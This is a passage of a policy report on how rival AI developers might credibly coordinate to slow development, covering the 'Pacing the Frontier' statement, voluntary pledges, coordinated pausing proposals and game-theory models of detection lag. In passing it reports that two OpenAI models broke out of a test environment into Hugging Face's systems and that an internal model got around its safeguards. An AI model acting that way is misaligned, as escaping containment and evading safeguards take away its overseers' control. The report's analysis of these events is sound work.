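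Joint appearances by rivals can also change how their supporters feel. In 2020 the candidates for governor of Utah, the Republican Spencer Cox and the Democrat Chris Peterson, made an advertisement together called #StandUnited. A team led by Stanford's Polarization and Social Change Lab later tested it in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which the University of Utah described as a "megastudy". It compared 25 treatments on 32,059 participants. The advertisement was one of only three that reduced partisan animosity, anti-democratic attitudes and support for political violence, according to KSL's *Eager to cool the political heat?*

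The study measured viewers' attitudes but did not test whether either candidate came to trust the other. For AI developers, the most likely benefit of a joint appearance would be indirect. If it made employees and investors less hostile to a competitor, executives would have less to lose by cooperating with that competitor.

Rivals may also learn about the danger itself from an endorsement. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI laboratories that each have private evidence about an approaching risk. If one warns the other, the other may suspect it of exaggerating to gain an advantage. Warnings are most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. A frontier developer is in that position because it can examine its own models. So if OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that AI may soon automate AI research, that is some confirmation that the danger is real,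 though it doesn't mean OpenAI would hold back if Anthropic did.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

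The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. By 12 August it had 1,376. Amodei signed, as did several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. thezvi noted that only xAI was conspicuously missing, and reproduced an estimate by Andrew Trask of how many employees had signed by the first evening:

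| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The employee totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's, which could mean its staff are more worried, or only that they felt safer signing a text their chief executive had signed.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the first day, when it had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. An anonymous signature alone is weak evidence, because nobody can hold the signer to it. But if some employees hid their names for fear of the consequences, the colleagues who signed openly were taking a risk.

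An employee's signature does not bind the employer. But a rival can learn from hundreds of signatures that many of the people who would have to carry out a secret breach of any future agreement have publicly asked for a way to slow down. Some of them might refuse to take part or report the breach.

### One text, many reasons

The statement's signatories wanted very different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Another OpenAI signatory, Jason Wolfe, wanted to begin with more transparency about training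 and internal use of models.

thezvi saw this breadth as an achievement and the ambiguity behind it as deliberate and correct. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was less impressed. He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" let the public think of recent security failures while signatories thought of AI replacing humanity.

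Soares was worried about honesty towards the public, but the same ambiguity limits what a rival can learn. Suppose again that A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is sincere. The figures below compare a broad statement, which nearly everyone would sign, with a narrow one that commits each signatory to a particular act:

| Statement | Sincere developers who sign | Opportunists who sign | A's belief if B signs | A's belief if B refuses |
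|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95% | 85% | 43% | 18% |
| Narrow | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |

A signature on the broad statement hardly changes A's mind, but a refusal does, because few sincere developers would refuse. With these invented numbers, A would learn more from xAI's absence than from OpenAI's presence. In reality, there are many innocent reasons for not signing. xAI's employees, for example, may have worried about their jobs.

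"Pacing the Frontier" was a broad statement that asked the government to act, set no date, and required nothing of the companies. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its research, published the month before, had already pointed to the need for tools to do this, so its support was no surprise.

Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios, so the company was not accepting terms that a competitor had set. This may be a good sign for future negotiations, since it suggests that people at rival companies could agree on a text. But a company that helps write a statement can make sure that signing it won't harm its own interests.

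Some readers thought the signatories had offered more than they had. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described their request as a demand to slow AI development until people could be sure of controlling the models. A developer can benefit from this sort of misunderstanding because it appears to have promised restraint but can truthfully deny it later. A rival ought to check the statement's wording before deciding how much weight to give the signature.

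### Two letters in five days

Four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported that he rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models. OpenAI supported both open models and the statement on pacing in the same week. Google's employees signed the statement after their company had signed the letter.

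The two positions are compatible. A government could promote open models now and still want tools to slow the most advanced systems later, and OpenAI's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" explicitly included the open-source community. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so widespread open release would make future pacing harder. If a company signs both letters, its rivals would not learn which position it would give up until the two came into conflict.

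Anthropic did not sign the letter on open models, as the blogger Simon Willison pointed out. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic probably lost some goodwill by declining to join most of its competitors, so that decision is better evidence of its priorities than its praise for Hassabis's plan. But its position was also partly in its own interest, because Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), which would protect Anthropic's products.

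### What the critics suspected

Critics of "Pacing the Frontier" accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief thought all these criticisms had merit (*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The statement proposed no licence, fee or test that a newcomer would have to pass, so it did not directly cause capture. The risk of capture would come later, when officials looked for experts to design the tools and found that most worked for the signatories' employers.

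The companies also had commercial reasons to want clearer rules. Nolan reported that export controls had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A company facing unpredictable restrictions might prefer an international system even if it had no interest in restraint.

A suspicious rival could also point out that Anthropic stood to gain from looking responsible, because its stock-market listing was less than four months away. But warning that the company might lose control of its products and need to slow down would be an odd way to attract investors. Publicity is an even less likely motive for the 267 people who withheld their names, and the hundreds of signatories at OpenAI and Google had no obvious reason to help Anthropic sell shares.

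The charge that the companies could have stopped by themselves is harder to answer. The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Yet OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, both without the international tools that the signatories had requested. Those delays were short, and a longer one would have been far riskier, so the argument about competition still has force. But it also gave every developer a respectable reason to wait for Washington, including any opportunist that preferred to wait.

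## Pledges that are costly to break

A developer that doesn't want to wait for the US government to act can promise restraint, alone or with its rivals. The promise is binding only if the developer would suffer for breaking it. For that to happen, someone has to notice the breach, show that it was one, and be able to take away something the developer values.

Vague wording makes it harder to show that a pledge was broken. In the earlier example, an opportunist stood to gain 5 from being trusted and to lose 20 if exposed. Suppose a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered. If nobody could dispute that it was a breach, the expected loss is 10 and the opportunist keeps its word. If vague wording let it explain away 60% of discovered breaches, the expected loss falls to 4 (0.5 × 0.4 × 20), which is less than the gain of 5, so it breaks the pledge.

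### Who could punish a breach

Employees are the most likely to notice a broken pledge, because they see training schedules that outsiders don't. They can also resign or tell a journalist. Amodei wrote that once a few recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies almost always take more interest in it. The same pressure should discourage a company from dropping a practice its staff joined for. The blogger thezvi questioned what recruits say in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because candidates who want the job have a reason to name whatever practice the company is proud of. If candidates are doing this, fewer people would leave over a broken pledge than the job interviews suggest.

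Customers could leave a developer that breaks its pledge, but they can't see its training runs, and a secret breach may well give them a better product.

Investors and courts matter more now that Anthropic is a listed company. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches. The blogger believed that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, so outsiders couldn't check how long the delay was. The disclosure probably also gave investors less reason to complain about the delay, since it had warned them that safety measures may slow the company down.

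Regulators have some power over written promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but set no limit on how fast models can improve, according to Business Standard. A company can also separate its legal promises from its ambitious ones. As thezvi pointed out, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document that sets out which safeguards its models need.

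### Promises a company makes alone

Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic then rewrote the policy so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Changing a policy openly is more honest than breaking it in secret, and Anthropic's rivals at least learned that its policy had changed. But a promise doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. There is little sign that the change hurt Anthropic, and nine months later investors bought $81 billion of its shares.

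The new condition is also hard to apply, because Anthropic's lead depends partly on models its rivals have not released. The top American developers are only a few months apart, so a company could nearly always argue that its lead was not significant. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November under the weaker policy, but its rivals could not have counted on that beforehand.

A rival can't rely on a promise that its author expects to change, but keeping such policies loose may still be the quickest way to learn how to manage the risks. Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, made this case in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He acknowledged that "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities, were often vague and that companies labelled them as preliminary. He compared them to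 an early version of a product, which a company releases, finds fault with and improves, and argued that waiting for well-researched commitments could take decades. In his view, critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions.

Some promises depend on facts that the company itself judges. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely. Outsiders cannot observe what a company believes, and thezvi saw no explanation of why Amodei thought he would notice in time and then act. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research has a similar gap, because safety work is exempt and, as Tech Trenches observed, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

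### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can instead promise to slow down if its rivals do. This looks like a good answer to the fear of slowing down alone. If the developer could reliably confirm that its rivals had stopped before it did, it would never get the worst payoff in the tables and would need no trust.

If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. For a pause to begin, one company has to go first, or both have to respond to something they can see, such as a set date or a third party's announcement.

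A pledge to pause if a rival pauses is harder to rely on when nobody can check whether the rival has done so. If the developer making the pledge insists on proof, it will never get it and so will never have to pause, which makes the pledge worthless as a signal. If it accepts the rival's word, a false announcement can trick it into stopping, which makes the pledge dangerous to the developer.

Adding rivals makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose A needs to be at least two-thirds sure that every rival is complying before it pauses. A thinks each rival is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all comply is 73%, so A pauses. With four, the chance falls to 66%, so A does not pause.

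An opportunist risks little by signing a pledge to pause only if an unlikely condition is met. If pausing would mean a loss of 8 but the condition has only a 5% chance of being met, the expected loss from signing is 0.4. Tech Trenches made this complaint in June 2026 about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

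### Coordinated pausing

One way round the problem is to choose a trigger that is easier to check than a rival's restraint. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using a failed safety test. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
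2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

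Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who checks compliance and who decides when the pause is over:

| Version | Who checks | What enforces it | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
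| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everybody | The audit contract | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

They thought the mutual auditor struck the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, though they wanted a legal requirement eventually. An auditor also means that no developer has to decide to stop first. Each promises in advance to stop when the auditor calls for it, without waiting for another's announcement.

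A leading developer could still dishonestly report a failure to hold its competitors back, and a lagging one might welcome a failure because it would get time to catch up. Developers might also be tempted to hide a failure by training a model to pass the tests, or by having the auditor test one model and releasing another. Alaga and Schuett noted that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited was different from the one OpenAI deployed. They suggested secret test questions and digital fingerprints of the model's weights as partial remedies. They did not say where the danger threshold should be or how to decide which models are "similar", and developers would probably argue mostly about those two points.

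A contract does not guarantee a pause either. Courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could carry on training and pay the penalty. If four months of unopposed progress were worth $10 billion to it, it would still come out ahead after paying a $2 billion penalty. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggested tying penalties to revenue. They also suggested that cloud providers could refuse to supply computing power during a pause, which would stop a developer that rents its chips but not one that owns them. Even a developer that complied could keep improving its algorithms on small models and then make a sudden jump when the pause ended.

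Developers might accept more scrutiny than one would expect. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Letting rival laboratories inspect each other was one of the least popular ideas, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from laboratories rated it higher than academics did (1.2 versus 0.3), although the difference was not statistically significant.

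### Losing future deals

A developer that breaks its word can also lose future business with the others. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that would pair up developers to share computing power, data and some research findings. The broker would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The fee works like a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Sharing does harm by speeding up both partners, so the fee should match the extra risk each deal creates.

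The proposal starts from a model by Tan (2025) in which developers race to deploy AI worth V. Let I be the investment needed, D the damage if the AI is unsafe, π the chance that it is safe, and f the share of the value that goes to the developer that comes second. Then:

- developers start racing when V reaches **I / ((1 − 2f)π)**
- racing is worth the risk only when V reaches **(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − f)π)**

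The first line omits D because a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the size of the damage doesn't affect the decision to get ahead. With I = 10, D = 100, f = 20% and π = 80%, racing starts at a value of 21 but makes sense only from 47. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "Suicide Region". If safety research raised π to 97%, racing would start at 17.2 and make sense from 16.8, so the gap would close.

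Two developers that have met through the broker could make their next deal in private to save the fee. If the broker found out, it would exclude them from all later deals, without needing a court. Suppose each developer saves 2 by dealing in private, and each later deal would be worth 3 to it. Losing just one later deal would then outweigh the saving.

However, joining does not oblige a developer to slow down, and an opportunist would profit from the deals as much as anyone else, so a rival can infer very little about a developer's good faith from its membership. Kapelko also acknowledged that some alignment research makes models more capable. If too much of the fund went to such research, every deal would speed up the race without improving safety enough to compensate.

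### When commitments beat having none

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models optional pledges between two developers racing for a large prize. Safe developers bear a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and, in the paper's settings, move at speed 1.5. A winner that took risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

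If we ignore the small sums earned along the way, the race comes down to four payoffs. With a 60% chance of disaster, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each, but if only one is unsafe, it gets 0.6 on average and the safe one gets nothing. With a 75% chance of disaster, a lone unsafe developer gets only 0.375 on average and two unsafe ones get 0.19 each. The race then becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of 60%, meaning that a developer does better by being safe only if the other is more than 60% likely to be safe too.

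In this model, both developers do better by taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, safe developers win out without any help. In between, safety is better for both, but developers copy whoever is doing best and end up unsafe. Pledges matter most in this middle range. The lower threshold assumes that only the risk-taker loses its winnings in a disaster. If a disaster also harmed everyone else, a 30% risk would be much harder to justify.

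Han and colleagues then let developers pledge safety before each race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other pledges too, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Passive pledger | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Always unsafe |
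| Safe loner | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the enforcer, from 1 to 0.7 when punishment is efficient, which still leaves the enforcer ahead. When punishment is inefficient, the enforcer has to stop completely to slow the cheat down.

Open racers dominated when the risk was low, and safe loners dominated when it was high. Enforcers dominated in the lower part of the middle zone, but cheats could survive there if punishment was inefficient. In the comparison case, developers could punish any unsafe rival, whether or not it had made a pledge. Punishment that did little harm to the punisher then suppressed risk-taking even where risk-taking was beneficial in the model, while inefficient punishment left too much risk-taking in the middle zone. Pledges helped with both problems. An outside institution could also do the punishing, though halving the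 penalty weakened the results in the middle zone.

Enforcers beat open racers partly because of the penalty for cheats and partly because enforcers refused to act safely with anyone who had not pledged. A developer that wants its pledge to influence a rival should therefore make clear what it will do if the rival does not pledge.

The model assumes that enforcers always detect a breach, which leaves out the main difficulty in this report. Suppose they catch a cheat only some of the time, and a caught cheat gets nothing. At a 60% chance of disaster, undetected cheating is worth 0.6 and honesty 0.5, so a 17% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. At a 40% chance of disaster, undetected cheating is worth 0.9, and deterring it takes a 44% chance of being caught. It is also unclear how one AI company could cut another's speed by two-thirds. Han and colleagues suggested damaging the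 cheat's reputation. The cheat would lose some customers and recruits, but this would hardly slow it that much.

### What companies did after signing

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects including safety testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

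| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, and those that signed in the second averaged 45%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had published guidance on meeting such commitments.

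These are scores for disclosure, so a company could have kept a promise and received no credit. That is especially likely for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%, because explaining your defences can help thieves. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and nobody scored above two-thirds.)

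High scores could be equally misleading. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. The best results were for labelling audio and images, at 92%, partly because half the companies had no models that produced either. The promise to protect children was so broad that the researchers accepted any constructive step. Meta got credit for working with a child-safety organisation, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

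The White House had set up no way to monitor the pledges. A competitor that wanted to know whether the others had kept theirs would have had to do what Wang and colleagues did, and would still have been unsure about the companies with low scores.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relied on goodwill. It had no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors could make a later promise easier to check, but a developer could comply fully with the Accord as described and still train its next model as fast as before.

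Two months later, OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

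OpenAI's proposal leaves out the details that would bind developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. OpenAI acknowledged that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Perplexity, the measure it prefers, also fails to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer might stay below a limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI did name one commitment that every developer should be willing to make, never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. A company seems very unlikely to refuse to sign that commitment or to admit breaking it.

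### Why competition law favours separate promises

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits, while Amodei wants Congress to impose them. Competition law is one reason to prefer Congress, because competitors that agree to develop their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel to a regulator.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not competition lawyers, set out the main rules. European law bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void, under Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may reject the argument that a restrictive agreement was good for the public in other ways.

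Their advice on staying within the law is to avoid most of what makes a joint commitment believable:

- Developers should make their commitments independently, without discussing them with each other.
- When they warn others about a dangerous capability, they should not mention plans to pause or encourage others to pause.
- They should avoid sharing commercially sensitive information.
- They should not retaliate against companies that refuse to take part.

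Companies can still make parallel promises, like the separate announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 November. "We will delay our model" is legally safer than "We will delay ours if you delay yours". But if each company has to promise separately, they haven't agreed on what counts as a breach, and nobody has the right to check. Han and colleagues' enforcers, who punish cheats and race against anyone who won't pledge, would face serious legal risks. So would the members of Kapelko's scheme, who would be sharing data and research with their competitors.

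An independent auditor may help because it can tell each developer about a failed test without the developers talking to each other. Governments have also granted exemptions in other industries for matters of public importance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Some people would object to an exemption. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers, which could not afford to comply with the rules. This is a fair objection to any agreement that lets the leaders slow down together and also decide who may compete with them. The objection is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier models, which very few newcomers can afford to train.

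### The developer that never promised

Google did not join the slowdown. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors.

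The article is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals and is weak evidence of how fast Google was moving. Releases also lag behind training, so Google's four models might have come from training runs that finished months earlier. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, while it was delaying its next pretraining run.

Google had not broken a promise either. It had signed the Accord, but the Accord apparently set no limit on pace, and Google had never said it would delay a model. A pledge can bind only the company that makes it, so the more faithfully Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs, the more Google stood to gain.

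The developers that slow down could refuse to keep doing so unless the outsider joins, as the enforcers in Han and colleagues' model would. This puts pressure on the outsider when there are only two developers, but with three it also ends the restraint between the two that were willing. They could instead agree to end their pause once the outsider came too close, but they would have to judge its progress from its releases.

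Amodei proposes a law for every American frontier developer because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that nobody would restrain the officials who enforced such a law (reported by Freedom Bunker). An American law would also leave out Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most six to 12 months behind. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, four six-week delays in which American developers made no progress would use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

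## How long a hidden breach can last before cooperation fails

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

Companies that can't enforce an agreement can still punish a rival's breach by racing again themselves. If each expects the other to do this, both may hold back out of self-interest alone.

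In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races against a restrained rival and 2 if both race. If they play only once, racing always pays. Now suppose they play round after round, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. Both hold back until one discovers that the other has raced, and then both race forever. Economists call this a grim trigger. A cheat gets 4 a round until its rival finds out and 2 a round after that. If discovery takes k rounds, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

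**δ^k ≥ 1/2**

| Value of the next round relative to this one (δ) | Longest detection lag that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |

Retaliation can therefore restrain an opportunist, which signals alone cannot do, but only if the opportunist cares about the future and its rival discovers the breach soon enough. Secrecy lets the opportunist earn the payoff of 4 for more rounds and delays the punishment.

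### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

AI capabilities accumulate, so a developer that cheats for a while may keep its lead after its rival finds out. The table leaves this out because it treats every round alike. Fudenberg and Koh allow for it in their September 2026 paper on pacing, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, and sets a rising threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster could strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

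A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The firm discounts future profits at rate r. Pacing means advancing at speed g, the same speed as the threshold.

What the firms do depends largely on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold. If the hazard is constant, there are three regions:

| Hazard | Equilibrium | Reason |
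|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | A firm expects to earn more from an endless race than from pacing, despite the danger |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Pacing is better for both, but neither can bring it about alone |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | A leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows |

Good faith matters most in the middle region, which resembles the assurance game. Faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety knowledge improves almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

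Pacing also has to begin early, while the firms are only slightly above the threshold and still willing to pause until safety knowledge catches up. If they are far above it, the wait would be so long, and so dangerous in itself, that they would rather keep racing.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms develop models in secret and reveal them only on deployment, after a fixed delay L. This delay is the detection lag, the time between a breach and the rival's discovery of it. Each firm paces until it sees its rival do something inconsistent with pacing, then races forever. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore races alone for L units of time and builds a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

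Let P(0) be the value of pacing forever and B(L) the value of cheating with a lag of L. A longer lag makes cheating more valuable, so at intermediate risk pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than L\*, where:

**B(L\*) = P(0)**

Pacing fails however short the lag is if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but it can survive a lag of any length if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

The following example is an illustration worked out from these formulas, not a result from the paper. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a constant hazard of 0.75. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, which puts the firms in the middle region. Pacing forever is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. An open race from the start is worth 1/2.75, or 0.364, so both firms would rather pace. A firm that cheats gets:

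- (1 − e^(−2.25L)) / 2.25 while its rival is still pacing
- e^(−2.25L) / 2.75 once its rival has started racing

Added together, these give **B(L) = 0.444 − 0.081e^(−2.25L)**. This equals 0.4 when e^(−2.25L) is 0.55, so L\* is about 0.27.

| Detection lag (model time units) | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.4 |
| 0.27 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.4 |
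| 1 | 0.436 | 0.4 |

Even if its rival never found out, a developer that cheated would earn only 11% more than by pacing, because it would also face the risk of disaster. That gain is still enough to make pacing collapse.

It would be a mistake to read 0.27 as a number of weeks or months. The model's time unit is arbitrary, and nobody has measured the hazard or the effect of capabilities on profits for real companies. What the example can show is how the tolerable lag changes with the circumstances:

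| Change to the example | L\* |
|---|---|
| Hazard of 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Hazard of 0.75 (as above) | 0.27 |
| Hazard of 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Hazard of 0.75, but g = 0.6 | 0.83 |

The more dangerous both firms believe racing to be, the longer a breach can go undetected before cooperation fails. A firm that can't fully monitor its rival can therefore partly make up for this by convincing the rival of the danger. Faster safety progress helps even more, because it makes pacing more profitable and leaves a firm that cheats less room to pull ahead.

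With the same numbers, the chance to pace can also disappear quickly. Even without secrecy, once both firms have raced past the threshold for more than about 0.08 time units, they would rather continue than wait for safety knowledge to catch up.

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, because each firm will race if it expects the other to. Signals can therefore still help even when detection is fast.

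### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is what a secret model can do before its developer releases it. In the version with a lag, a model earns no profits and creates no danger until deployment. But Anthropic uses Claude to write most of its code, and the OpenAI model that got around its safeguards in September 2026 was an internal one. If hidden models speed up research, B(L) understates the appeal of cheating. If they are also dangerous, a developer that cheats faces the danger sooner, which should discourage cheating somewhat.

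The model also has only two firms, which start level, so retaliation can't hurt a third firm that kept its word.

Some omissions make the model too pessimistic. In the model, safety knowledge improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, but real developers can move engineers into safety work, as Anthropic did in November. The model's firms also care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the harm to society into account.

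Finally, in the model, a breach is always discovered once the lag is over, and the evidence is never wrong. A real rival might find nothing after a year, or find something that looks like a breach but isn't.

### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

Restraint can be as hard to see as cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the rival keeps advancing, which puts it ahead of the firm that stopped and adds to the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes can therefore be an equilibrium. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 time units.

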